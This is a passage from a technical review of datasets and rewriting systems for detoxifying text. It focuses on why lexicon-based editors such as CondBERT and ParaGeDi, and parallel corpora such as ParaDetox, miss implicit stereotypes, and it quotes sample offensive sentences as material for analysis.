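A smaller set, built from 1,000 remarks on microaggressions.com, is more useful for deciding whether to edit at all. GPT-3.5 wrote one harmful and one harmless context for each remark, and the researchers kept 172 remarks on which all three human judges agreed. For example, "Wow! You're so articulate!!" is harmful when a white person says it to a Black person in a professional setting, but harmless when a professor says it to a student in class. Without the context, a model can do no better than chance, since each remark appears once as harmful and once as harmless. With the context, GPT-3.5 still judged only 55% of the cases correctly, because it labeled nearly everything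 toxic. The best model that Zhou and colleagues trained on their own data reached 71%. Newer language models may well do better, but a rewriter with the same bias as GPT-3.5 would change the professor's compliment unnecessarily.

### How the datasets compare

In the table, the share without offensive words is Hartvigsen and colleagues' count, which they made with a list of swear words.

| Dataset | Who wrote the text | Size | Without offensive words | Implied meaning | Context |
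|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | People on Twitter, with some posts from elsewhere | 22,584 posts | 96.8% | Yes, for 6,346 posts | No |
| Social Bias Frames | People on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | 44,671 posts | 71.5% | Yes, for posts that target a group | Only whether the writer seems to belong to the group |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 274,186 statements | 98.2% | No | No |
| microaggressions.com accounts | People who report a slight | 2,934 accounts | 99.4% | No, but 1,300 have a theme | Yes, from the person reporting |
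| DynaHate | Annotators trying to fool a model | 41,255 entries | 83.3% | No | No |
| COBRA frames | GPT-3 statements with GPT-3.5 contexts | 32,582 records | Not counted, but the statements come from ToxiGen | Yes, machine-written | Yes, machine-written |

Toxic text can be explicit without containing offensive words. In DynaHate, 83% of the toxic text has no offensive words, but only 23% of the 15,065 hateful entries with a labeled type are animosity, the implicit type. About two thirds are derogation, which covers open attacks and insults and often contains no swear words. Selecting entries by type of hate is therefore a better way to find implicit examples in DynaHate.

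The datasets also borrow from each other. Sap's team included about 2,000 microaggressions that Breitfeller's team had collected, Hartvigsen's team used Breitfeller's material as examples for GPT-3, and ElSherief's team added posts from Social Bias Frames. COBRA frames start from ToxiGen. A developer who trains a system on one dataset and tests it on another can therefore be testing it on text from its training data, or on close imitations of that text.

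A developer couldn't use any of the six datasets to train a rewriter directly, or to score one against rewrites that people consider good. Parallel corpora such as ParaDetox do contain human rewrites, but mainly of explicit toxicity. Paying people to add rewrites to Latent Hatred wouldn't be straightforward. The insinuation is the whole message of "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange", so an honest annotator might leave the rewrite blank. Other posts, such as the one about Korean names, do contain something an annotator could keep. The first annotation to add would therefore be whether a post has any harmless content to save.

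### Disagreement, wrong labels and recent revisions

Annotators agree less on implicit toxicity than on open abuse. In DynaHate, agreement among validators, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, while animosity rose from 15% to 29% of the hateful entries. Some of the fall may have another cause, since from the third round annotators also took ideas from real hate sites. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, allows a cleaner comparison because the same project measured agreement on whether a tweet was hateful (0.69) and on whether the hate was implicit (0.51).

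The labels also depend on who the annotators are. In Social Bias Frames, 82% of the annotators were white, and all lived in the United States or Canada. They may have missed slights that members of the target groups would notice. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe annotators who rated a thank-you message to "MGTOW" as harmless, probably because they didn't recognise it as the name of a misogynistic movement.

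Other labels are wrong. *HateXScore* (2026), a study of how well models explain hate speech, points out that the post "hate white people" in Latent Hatred is labelled "not hateful". Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, found the opposite mistake in a tweet labelled "stereotypical", which reported that more Israeli Jews were moving to Berlin. They also criticise the rule of one class per post. A call for "aryan men & women" to rise up is classed as white grievance, though incitement fits it better. A rewriter that relied on these labels would edit the tweet about Berlin and leave "hate white people" unchanged.

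Papers also use different versions of the same dataset. Brook and Markov count 21,480 posts in Latent Hatred, about 1,100 fewer than the original paper reports, and *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) lists a large ToxiGen file with 250,951 statements instead of 274,186. Results from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the dataset has the same name.

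Text that people write for a dataset has its own faults. In DynaHate's second round, annotators wrote many sentences from the template "[Identity] are [negative attribute]", changing only the group, until the organisers banned templates. The organisers also found that their model did much worse on sentences by annotators whose work wasn't in the training data, so it had evidently learned some of the annotators' habits along with the signs of hate.

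One way to repair labels is to have a language model check them, as *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes for four general datasets totalling 107,800 entries. The method looks for training examples that cause a classifier's mistakes, has GPT-4o relabel them and replaces the old label wherever the two differ. This is inexpensive, but according to the paper, GPT-4 can misread sarcasm and overlook hate aimed at individuals. The new labels may therefore be least reliable on the implicit examples that most need checking.

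*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) makes more use of the implied statements, training a detector with them and concentrating on borderline cases. The paper warns that this can magnify labelling errors and the tendency to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. It recommends checking separately for false alarms on harmless mentions of a group, which would be sensible for a rewriter too.

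ParsHate's annotators highlighted the shortest passage that justified calling a tweet hateful, which a label or an implied statement doesn't identify. In a remark like "You're too pretty for a Black girl", such a highlight would mark the phrase for an editor to delete.

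## Why editors that look for offensive words miss implicit toxicity

Most detoxifiers have no human annotations showing which words to change, so they look for offensive vocabulary. Of three well-known designs, one deletes every word in a toxicity lexicon, CondBERT replaces the words that a toxicity classifier weights most heavily, and ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence while steering away from toxic wording. All three can handle a good deal of profanity, but given "Girls don't like maths" they tend to return the stereotype unchanged, reword it or change something irrelevant.

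### Deleting the words on a list

The simplest detoxifier removes any terms in a sentence that appear in a toxicity lexicon and returns the rest. PAN's 2024 competition included one as a baseline for entrants to beat. Dementieva and colleagues compiled the baseline's English list of 3,390 terms from openly available sources. Their lists for other languages ranged from 133 terms for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian.

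Deleting every word on a list of offensive terms turns "Girls are f***ing terrible at maths" into "Girls are terrible at maths", which is just as much a stereotype. It leaves "Girls don't like maths" unchanged because none of those words are on the list. Deletion can also make a sentence nonsensical if the offensive word is essential to its meaning. For example, "Girls are crap at maths" becomes "Girls are at maths".

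Deleting offensive words works fairly well on explicit toxicity. In PAN's automatic evaluation for English, deletion had a joint score of 0.447, compared with 0.061 for a baseline that copied the input and 0.602 for the best system. It beat 12 of the 31 entries, as well as a neural model that the organisers had trained on human rewrites. Some strong entrants also used deletion, including a system described in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox* (Sushko, 2024), which combined it with several models and finished in the top three of the automatic ranking.

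The test sentences suited deletion because the organisers had chosen ones with vulgar or profane words. The automatic score also overrated deletion. When people judged the English rewrites, deletion got 0.47, the lowest score of any system they assessed. The system they liked best had an automatic score of 0.408, lower than deletion's. One likely reason is that the automatic score was higher for rewrites that overlapped more with a human rewrite, and deleting a word or two leaves most of the sentence unchanged. For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues told the people writing new reference rewrites to delete words only as a last resort.

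### How CondBERT chooses and replaces words

CondBERT tries to avoid broken sentences by putting another word in place of the offensive one. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) describes an early version, and Dale and colleagues developed the English one. Both start with a very simple toxicity classifier, a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word in the sentence:

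P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the n words and b is a constant. Training gives a high weight to words that are much more common in toxic comments than in neutral ones. The classifier ignores word order, so "men talk over women" and "women talk over men" get the same probability.

CondBERT then edits a sentence in four steps:

1. It looks up a toxicity score for each word, based on the classifier's weights.
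2. It marks every word whose score is above a threshold t = max(0.2, s_max / 2), where s_max is the highest score in the sentence.
3. A masked language model proposes replacements for each marked word that fit the surrounding text.
4. CondBERT reranks the proposals, favouring those close in meaning to the original word and penalising those that are themselves toxic. It can use several words to replace one.

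The threshold adapts to the sentence. If one word is extremely offensive, mildly suspicious words fall below it, which keeps the system from replacing half the sentence. The floor of 0.2 keeps the system from editing a sentence in which every word has a low score.

The table applies these steps to three sentences. The scores are made up to show the arithmetic, and unlisted words score 0.

| Sentence | Toy toxicity scores | Threshold | Marked word | Output |
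|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That was a crap decision" | crap 0.90, decision 0.02 | 0.45 | crap | "That was a bad decision" |
| "Girls don't like maths" | girls 0.12, don't 0.03, like 0.01 | 0.20 | None | "Girls don't like maths" |
| "Girls are crap at maths" | girls 0.12, crap 0.90 | 0.45 | crap | "Girls are bad at maths" |

In "That was a crap decision", only "crap" scores above 0.45, which is half the highest score. Suppose the masked language model proposes "great" with a probability of 0.30, "sh*tty" with 0.20 and "bad" with 0.15. Choosing by probability alone would select "great" and reverse the speaker's opinion. Multiplying each probability by a toy similarity to "crap" (0.2 for "great", 0.9 for "sh*tty" and 0.7 for "bad") gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.105. If the penalty for toxic words then cuts the figure for "sh*tty" to a tenth, "bad" scores highest. The actual system combines probability,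 similarity and the toxicity penalty in a more complicated way, but they serve the same purposes.

In "Girls don't like maths", half the highest score is only 0.06, so the minimum threshold of 0.2 applies. No word reaches it, so the masked language model has no gap to fill and the sentence comes out unchanged.

"Girls are crap at maths" is arguably the worst case. As intended, CondBERT produces a fluent sentence without the vulgar word, but the stereotype remains. The edit turns explicit toxicity into implicit toxicity, which a moderator's word filter will no longer catch.

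Lowering the floor wouldn't solve the problem. With a floor of 0.1, CondBERT would mark "girls" in "Girls don't like maths", because that is the highest-scoring word. The masked language model might then propose "boys", which swaps one stereotype for another, or "students", which makes a different and probably false claim. The same could happen at the original floor if the classifier were trained on comments that often attack women and gave "girls" a score of 0.25.

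Adding up the weights of single words cannot represent how words combine. In "You're too pretty for a Black girl", the insult depends on the phrase "for a Black girl" coming after a compliment. "For" and "a" occur in almost every kind of comment, so their weights will be close to zero. "Black" may have a higher weight, but replacing it with "tall" would still leave an insult, now aimed at tall girls.

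### What CondBERT does to real sentences

In the examples Hallinan and colleagues printed to compare CondBERT with their own method, CondBERT changed only the capitalization of "What's the difference? All these Orientals are the same". It also left alone a joke about having no time "to pick all that cotton", which alludes to slavery using a word that is inoffensive in nearly every other sentence.

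Other sentences did change, but often in the wrong place. CondBERT rewrote "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" as "it is totally valid to say that many of these people are inferior". The new sentence no longer names the group but still calls people inferior. Similarly, "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" became "i just don't like them, and that is my choice". In a conversation about gay people, everyone would still know who "them" was. CondBERT probably replaced the names of these groups because they had high weights from appearing so often in abusive comments.

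Some of CondBERT's edits are hard to explain. It changed "Your brother is such a girl!", which uses "girl" as an insult, to "my older brother is such a lucky one!" This removed the insult but also changed whose brother the sentence is about. In a complaint about exams, CondBERT replaced "ugh exams suck" with "the final exams in english language" and kept a hashtag that used "gayer than aids" as an insult. The hashtag had no spaces between its words, so a classifier that looks up whole words would not have found them.

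These examples show that the failures in the toy example happen in practice. Hallinan and colleagues chose them to illustrate the advantages of a rival method, so they can't be used to estimate how often CondBERT fails.

### Why ParaGeDi restates the stereotype

ParaGeDi, also by Dale and colleagues, doesn't choose words to replace. It uses a paraphraser, a model trained to say the same thing in different words, and writes a new sentence from start to finish. At each word, a separate language model steers the paraphraser towards neutral text. The probability of the next word is

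P(y_t | y_<t, x, c) ∝ P_para(y_t | y_<t, x) × P_style(c | y_<t, y_t)

where x is the original sentence, y_<t is what the system has written so far, y_t is a possible next word and c is the style it should have, in this case neutral. P_para is the paraphraser's probability for the word. P_style is the probability that the text would still be neutral with that word added. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the system rescales the products to add up to 1.

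P_style comes from a class-conditioned language model, which learns from texts that carry a label for their style. It can estimate how probable the same words are in toxic writing and in neutral writing. If the two styles are equally common to begin with, then

P_style(neutral | text) = P(text | neutral) / (P(text | neutral) + P(text | toxic))

Suppose, again with toy numbers, that ParaGeDi is paraphrasing "Girls are crap at maths" and has written "Girls are". The paraphraser gives "crap" a probability of 0.5 and "bad" 0.3. The style model gives 0.05 for the text with "crap" and 0.8 for the text with "bad". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.025 for "crap" and 0.24 for "bad", so ParaGeDi chooses "bad".

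Suppose ParaGeDi is rewriting "Girls don't like maths" and has written "Girls". For the next word, the paraphraser gives "dislike" a probability of 0.6 and "don't" 0.3. Neither word is typical of toxic comments, so the style model gives both 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.27, which leaves the order unchanged, so the steering has no effect and the system writes "Girls dislike maths". The paraphraser is designed to preserve meaning, so it keeps the stereotype, and a better paraphraser would keep it even more faithfully.

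Several of ParaGeDi's outputs in Hallinan and colleagues' comparison show this. The cotton joke became "Because nobody has time to pick up all the cotton", which is more formal but makes the same allusion. "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" became "I just don't like the Gays", which drops even the speaker's acknowledgement that this was a choice.

ParaGeDi can also lose the meaning. It turned "Ugh, I hate living here. There's so many black people around" into "I've been living here for a long time", which removes the complaint along with the racism. In another sentence, it replaced an ableist slur with "monk", so the speaker refused to eat food that a monk had touched.

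Hallinan and colleagues ran ParaGeDi without its usual last step, which generates several paraphrases and uses a toxicity classifier to select one. That step might have prevented some of the stranger results. It would be less likely to help with "Girls dislike maths". The alternatives might be "Girls don't enjoy maths" and "Girls aren't keen on maths", and a classifier that rates all three sentences as harmless can't identify a better one.

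ParaGeDi's failure is harder for a user to notice than CondBERT's. If CondBERT returns a sentence unchanged, the user can see that it did nothing. ParaGeDi's paraphrase looks like an edit, so a moderator in a hurry may assume that it has fixed the problem.

CondBERT and ParaGeDi both do fairly well on explicit toxicity. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) lists their results on the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox. Both had a joint score of 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the human rewrites. CondBERT preserved more of the content (0.77 against 0.71), while ParaGeDi was more fluent (0.88 against 0.82). Dale and colleagues acknowledge that both methods rely on toxic texts containing marker words that have neutral synonyms. "Crap" can be replaced with "bad", but replacing any word in "Girls don't like maths" with a synonym would leave the sentence unfair to girls.

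### Prompts that ask for offensive words

A prompt can restrict a large language model to replacing words, even though the model can respond to much more than single words. Pesaranghader and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase each sentence "by only replacing offensive, harmful, and swear words" and to keep the rest. With no examples in the prompt, the model reached a joint score of 0.70 on ParaDetox, higher than the human rewrites. Ten well-chosen examples raised the score to 0.77.

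One of the paper's two methods for choosing examples searched for training sentences that shared a toxic word with the input, so it finds nothing when the input has no toxic word. The other used sentence embeddings to find similar sentences, so it would still return examples for "Girls don't like maths". But many of those would demonstrate a simple replacement, like the change from "stupid retort" to "pointless retort" in one of the paper's prompts.

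The instruction itself is a bigger obstacle. A model that kept all the inoffensive words couldn't rewrite "Girls don't like maths" as "One of my pupils doesn't like maths", because that changes the subject of the sentence. A current model may well recognise the stereotype, and the word "harmful" in the instruction gives it some freedom to change the sentence. Prompt writers should still ask for changes to what the sentence implies and allow the model to alter ordinary words.

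### A 2025 system with a lexicon and a classifier

A team called ylmmcl combined several of these ideas for PAN's 2025 competition. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, describe a process with three stages:

1. The system puts tags around any words in the sentence that appear in a toxicity lexicon.
2. A language model with about 3.7 billion parameters rewrites the sentence, following a prompt to pay special attention to the tagged words.
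3. A toxicity classifier checks the result. If it gives a probability of toxicity above 0.5, the sentence goes through the rewriting model again.

The rewriting model was already strong, since an earlier version was among the best systems in 2024. The team trained it further on 3,600 human-written pairs in nine languages and 600 artificial pairs in six others. They made the artificial pairs by inserting toxic keywords into template sentences and matching each sentence with a neutral version. Such pairs train a model to treat toxicity as a word added to an otherwise acceptable sentence.

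The system came ninth, with an average joint score of 0.612 across languages. In English, it scored 0.922 for style accuracy but only 0.604 for content similarity. An earlier version, without the classifier or the extra training, had scored 0.899 and 0.676, so content similarity fell by more than style accuracy rose.

Lai-Lopez and colleagues report that the system handles profanity and direct insults reliably but often fails on sarcasm and subtle stereotypes. Yet when describing the method, they say the tags help detect implicit toxicity. The first claim is more believable because a lexicon can't tag a sentence that contains none of its words, though they give no separate score for implicit text.

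Their example of an implicit failure is also poor. The system rewrote "New Zealanders are a pack of c*nts" as "New Zealanders need to get a mention". The original is explicitly toxic because it contains a swear word and insults a whole nationality. The rewrite is nonsense, but it contains no obvious stereotype. The system failed to express whatever content was left without the insult, if there was any, rather than missing an insinuation.

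In another of their examples, the system changed "Tell me how big your boobs are and I'll stop" to "Tell me how big your breasts are and I'll stop", replacing an informal word with a neutral one but leaving the sexual harassment intact. Lai-Lopez and colleagues suggest "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop", which is less offensive but still pressures the listener to answer.

The repeated check helps only when the classifier rejects the rewrite. If the lexicon tags nothing in "Girls don't like maths" and the model copies the sentence, a classifier that scores the copy below 0.5 will accept it. Lowering that limit would send more sentences back for another attempt, but the rewriting model would still have no information about what was wrong with them. Even at 0.5, second attempts sometimes produced "Please be kind", whatever the original sentence was about.

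## Why the training pairs leave implicit toxicity out

CondBERT and ParaGeDi look for toxic wording because their builders had no human rewrites to train them on. A model trained on a parallel corpus learns from what people changed, so it could in principle learn to drop the stereotype from "Girls don't like maths". But the corpora contain few such sentences. Their builders mostly left them out on purpose, and the usual quality checks would reject a good rewrite anyway.

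The training pairs have a large effect on a model's output. Logacheva and colleagues tested BART, a language model that turns one text into another. Without training on pairs, it almost always copied its input, and a toxicity classifier rated only 1% of its outputs non-toxic. Training on 1,000 examples raised this to 83%, and training on all of ParaDetox to 89%. When people judged 200 rewrites, they found 76% of the fully trained model's outputs non-toxic, faithful and fluent, compared with 37% for ParaGeDi and 15% for CondBERT. A model that copies by default will probably keep copying the kinds of sentence that its training pairs leave out.

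A system trained without a large set of pairs still has this problem if its toxic training sentences are explicit. The system in *Text Detoxification* (2025) learned from rewards for removing toxicity and keeping the meaning. It handled implicit toxicity poorly, which the paper attributes mainly to a lack of implicit examples in the training data.

### The three steps behind ParaDetox

Logacheva and colleagues began with 21,000 sentences, a third each from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of toxic comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. They used only sentences that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.8. Crowd workers then carried out three tasks:

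1. A worker rewrites the sentence so that it doesn't sound offensive and means the same, or clicks "I can't rewrite the text". The worker can give a reason, such as that removing the offence would change the meaning.
2. Other workers see the original and the rewrite and say whether they mean the same.
3. Other workers say whether the rewrite contains "offenses or swear words".

Three people tried to rewrite each sentence. They were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for answering "I can't rewrite" only if someone else agreed. The team collected 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences for about $812.

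This works well when the only problem is one rude word. But "Girls don't like maths" would probably not reach the workers, because a classifier is unlikely to score it above 0.8. The table shows what would probably happen if it reached them.

| Worker's answer | Same meaning? | Offences or swear words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Girls aren't keen on maths" | Yes | Yes, if the checker objects to the stereotype | Rejected |
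| "Girls aren't keen on maths" | Yes | No, if the checker looks only for rude words | Accepted, with the stereotype intact |
| "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" | No | Not asked | Rejected |
| "I can't rewrite the text" | Not asked | Not asked | Left out |

The only answer that removes the stereotype fails the meaning check, so the worker who wrote it earns nothing, and only an answer that keeps the stereotype can enter the corpus. "Girls are crap at maths" could enter in the same way, paired with "Girls are bad at maths", and a model trained on that pair would learn to keep the stereotype.

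Logacheva and colleagues also searched a large collection of machine-generated paraphrases for pairs in which the classifier rated one sentence toxic and the other neutral. Workers approved 1,393 of a sample of 6,000 pairs. This search would miss most stereotypes too, since the classifier would rate "Girls don't like maths" and "Girls dislike maths" about the same.

### What the workers rejected

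Not every rejected sentence is implicitly toxic. Logacheva and colleagues print 11 sentences that workers rejected because the content itself was toxic. One, "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", is a stereotype with no offensive word. Most of the others are only insults, such as "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both".

Workers also rejected sentences because they saw no toxicity in them. One was "you people complete lack morals", which could demean a group, depending on who "you people" are. Another was a question about how students of colour could learn in "such a toxic environment of white supremacy". The workers were right to reject this one, because it is a complaint about racism that the classifier had mistakenly scored as toxic.

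The Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite. Workers produced acceptable versions of 3,054 of them, compared with 4,947 of the Reddit sentences. Edits to common swear words made up about 3% of the changes to the Jigsaw comments and 28% of the changes to the Reddit sentences. This fits the idea that sentences are harder to rewrite when the harm isn't in a swear word. However, the researchers' list of swear words was short, so many of the Jigsaw comments may contain ordinary insults like "idiot".

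The test set also excludes any sentences that couldn't be detoxified, so a system can score well on ParaDetox without being able to handle a stereotype. Logacheva and colleagues did publish the sentences that workers marked as impossible to rewrite, and sorting the stereotypes from the plain insults would be an easy way to start a corpus of implicit examples.

### Rules that exclude implicit toxicity

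Later projects stated the exclusion outright. *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) extended the three steps to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish and gave other teams instructions for adding new languages. These instructions cover only explicit toxicity. Where no labelled dataset exists, a team should search for toxic keywords and keep sentences in which these make up less than half of the text.

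In their limitations section, they say the task could be described as "paraphrase from the rude to neutral style". New wording can make a rude sentence acceptable if its message is harmless, but a faithful paraphrase of an implicitly toxic sentence will keep the toxic message. They conclude that a corpus covering sarcasm or racism would need a more sophisticated definition of detoxification. The second check would also need a question other than "Do these sentences mean the same?", perhaps whether the rewrite keeps the writer's harmless point.

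PAN's 2024 competition also left out implicit toxicity, because its organisers considered it hard to rewrite such text so that the intent is no longer toxic. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) describe building five of the competition's nine datasets. They accepted vulgar or profane sentences but excluded deep insults and hatred of individuals or groups, a sensible rule for collecting pairs that people can agree on.

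### How many sentences each team kept

The share of candidates that ended up with a rewrite varies widely between languages.

| Language | Candidates | Rewritten | Share | How the team chose candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 2,700 | 2,122 | 79% | Tweets with obscene words from a list |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% | Comments with one to five listed toxic words and a very high classifier score |
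| English (ParaDetox) | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% | Comments that a classifier scored above 0.8 |
| Spanish | 720 | 337 | 47% | A hate speech dataset and a keyword search |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% | Posts that people had labelled offensive, toxic or hateful |
| Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% | Forum posts with listed keywords |

A high share of rewritten candidates doesn't mean that a language has less implicit toxicity. The Chinese candidates came from a dataset of 12,011 comments on subjects such as gender, race and region. The team discarded nearly nine tenths of these before rewriting, including every comment without a listed toxic word. The German team used human labels instead of keywords, so more sentences without vulgar words could reach the annotators, and fewer than a third of the candidates were rewritten.

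MultiParaDetox attributes the high rejection rate for Spanish candidates to the amount of hate speech among them. That may be right, but the rejection rate was even higher for Russian candidates (65%), which came from general collections of toxic comments.

The Japanese figure has a simpler explanation. Dementieva and colleagues, who describe the data for PAN's 2025 competition, report that the annotator rejected most of the remaining posts because the whole text was toxic. The posts came from an anonymous forum and each contained a word from a list of inappropriate words, so many were probably just abuse.

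Other teams in the 2025 competition filtered out implicit toxicity more directly:

- The Hebrew team had a language model sort comments from a news forum into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and inoffensive. They kept only the explicit ones, so they had a set of implicit examples and put it aside.
- The French team started with comments labelled toxic or scored at least 50 out of 100 by Perspective. A language model then removed those it considered impossible to detoxify. Among the comments with Perspective scores, it removed about half of those that scored 75 or more but only 22% of the milder ones.
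- The Italian team used tweets from datasets of misogyny and hatred of gay and transgender people, but dropped those that Perspective rated as not toxic enough. They did this even though, as the organisers acknowledge, a text can be hateful without being toxic.

The French figures are further evidence that rejected sentences are often extreme rather than subtle. The team's Perspective threshold would already have removed most subtle ones.

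Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, is a partial exception. The team drew on 9,725 aggressive posts, about half of which were labelled "covertly aggressive". One researcher went through them and stopped after finding 600 that could be detoxified. The organisers don't report how many of the 600 were covert, and the researcher may have skipped covert posts more often than others.

The approach hasn't changed much since. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* describes Tatar annotators who followed the 2025 guidelines and made as few changes as possible. Small edits suit a sentence with one swear word better than a sentence that expresses a stereotype.

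This selection can also distort conclusions about how to detoxify text. Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the edits in nine languages and concluded that local changes with fluent substitutes are generally enough. They had chosen the sentences for their vulgar words, which made that conclusion likely.

### Rewrites by experts

Hiring experts helps somewhat. For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) had three sociolinguists rewrite about 2,000 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. The experts could paraphrase a whole comment if changing a few words wasn't enough. The dataset also includes the post or comment that each removed comment replied to, and Atwell and colleagues say it contains some implicit cases that depend on this context.

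Before the experts saw the comments, a classifier had removed any it considered inoffensive. The experts then discarded any they couldn't fix without changing the intent. The printed examples are mostly explicit. In one, the experts rewrote a question about what "backward" country someone lived in as "What country do you live in?" This removes the insult, but if the other person had just said they were American, the new question would still suggest that they didn't belong in America.

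### ParaDeHate

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, introduced ParaDeHate, which applies ParaDetox's three steps to hate speech. They replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote the rewrites and checked their meaning and toxicity. The input was 11,905 posts that people had labelled hateful in four existing datasets. The model refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, but a longer prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those. The final dataset has 8,276 pairs and cost $3.39 in usage fees.

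Subtracting the 4,103 refusals from 11,905 and adding back the 474 gives exactly 8,276. Every rewrite the model produced is therefore in the dataset, so the two checks apparently rejected none. In ParaDetox, human checkers rejected most of the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini may have written much better ones, but it also checked them itself.

Model refusals filter posts differently from a worker's "I can't rewrite", since they depend on how sensitive a particular model is to alarming content. In a trial with 20 toxic sentences, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 80% and the larger GPT-4o only 70%. Refusals may well remove more slurs and threats than quiet stereotypes, so they could leave a larger share of implicit posts than human workers would. However, the six printed examples, which the table describes without the slurs, don't show this.

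| Original post | Rewrite | The group | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an anti-gay slur for someone who keeps "twitter secrets" | "you're not being open" | Gone | Replaced by an accusation of secrecy |
| Addresses readers with an anti-gay slur and tells them to stop promoting each other | "Alright everyone" | Gone | Kept |
| "I hate people who agree with everything I say" | "I find it frustrating when people always agree with me" | None in the original | Kept, but milder |
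| Says Trump called Maxine Waters "low iq" but forgot to add several racist and sexist insults | Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors" | Gone | The remark about her IQ remains |
| Uses a sexist insult for someone who meddles | "It seems inappropriate to involve yourself" | Gone | Kept |
| Uses an ableist slur for a heckler at a golf tournament and asks someone to choke him | Asks someone to "stop the person" | Gone | Kept, without the violence |

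None of the originals makes a general claim about a group. They mention groups only in insults aimed at particular people, so removing the insult also removes the mention of the group. The examples therefore don't show what the model would do with "Muslims are looting old people's homes", where the group is the subject of the accusation.

Two of the rewrites also have their own problems. The one about Waters, a Black congresswoman, repeats the remark about her intelligence, and "additional" suggests that there was more to say. In the first example, the writer had just called someone gay, so the model's replacement for the slur, "not being open", could insinuate that he is hiding it.

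Yuan and colleagues don't count the implicit posts in their data, but their test results give a rough idea of the share. A toxicity classifier passed 31% of the posts unedited and 65% after toxic words were removed. Some of the 31% must be implicit hate that the classifier missed. Others may be mislabeled harmless posts, like the complaint about people who always agree. The figure also leaves out implicit posts that the classifier flagged, perhaps because they named a group. The implicit share could be well above or below a third, and someone would have to read the posts to find out.

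### Corpora that come closer

There still seems to be no large public corpus that pairs real stereotypes or insinuations with human rewrites. The examples in *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs* (2024) suggest that two collections of biased sentences and their supposedly less biased counterparts don't fill this gap. CrowS-Pairs, which researchers use to test models for bias, matches "Fat people can never really be attractive" with the same sentence about thin people. In WIKIBIAS, one edit changes "race" to "ethnic details" in a sentence about prison records that didn't demean anyone. Another tones down praise for a "black creature", a card in the game *Magic: The Gathering*.

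In *K/DA*, Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025) made the closest thing to a corpus of implicit toxicity with rewrites, a set of about 7,500 Korean pairs. They started with neutral sentences, found related slang in posts from online communities and had GPT-4 Turbo write offensive versions. The model then checked that each version kept the meaning and was implicitly offensive. Because each pair starts from a neutral sentence, every offensive version has a harmless counterpart, so the corpus has no equivalent of the posts in Latent Hatred that consist only of an insinuation.

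Jeon and colleagues also use "implicit" more broadly than most researchers. In a sample of online comments, 64% of those they called implicit were community slang or disguised profanity, which an up-to-date toxicity lexicon could catch. In one of their pairs, the original comment uses a derogatory word for older people and says home shopping is "totally" their thing. The neutral version replaces the word but keeps the generalisation, so a model trained on it would learn to rename the group and keep the stereotype.

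Training on these pairs lowered the implicit offensiveness of rewrites on similar text, from 1.60 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 for K/DA's own test sentences. Rewrites of a separate set of Korean comments showed no improvement, scoring 1.39 without the training and 1.51 after it. Jeon and colleagues blame the narrow range of neutral sentences they started from.

*AraDetox* (2026) covers several Arabic dialects and takes its posts from ten existing datasets, including one of misogynistic tweets. Its human raters judged separately whether a rewrite removed the offence, kept the "main meaning and communicative intent" and added anything new. The separate scores show which requirement a rewrite failed. But if the writer's intent was to demean women, a rewrite cannot both remove the offence and keep that intent.

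The missing pairs may be fairly easy to generate but harder to check. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GPT-4 to turn explicit hate into insinuations and stereotypes, and kept 375 that preserved the hateful meaning. It also generated non-hateful versions of hateful statements, but used them only to check that detectors weren't flagging every rephrased text.

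## Finding the words to change by comparing two language models

Without training pairs for implicit toxicity or a toxicity lexicon that covers it, a rewriting system needs another way to choose which words to change. MaRCo (Mask and Replace with Context) finds the places where the predictions of two language models differ most, one tuned on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. Hallinan and colleagues released it in 2022 and published it in 2023, and they seem to have been the first to test a detoxifier mainly on subtle toxicity. MaRCo changed sentences that CondBERT and ParaGeDi left more or less as they were, but in the printed examples it usually did so by removing the name of a group, and it often lost much of the writer's meaning.

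### Three copies of one model

MaRCo uses three copies of BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged sentences. BART can fill a gap with several words or with none, so a rewrite can be longer or shorter than the original.

- The base model is BART without any further training.
- The expert is BART after further training on 1 million non-toxic comments.
- The anti-expert is BART after further training on 100,000 overtly toxic comments.

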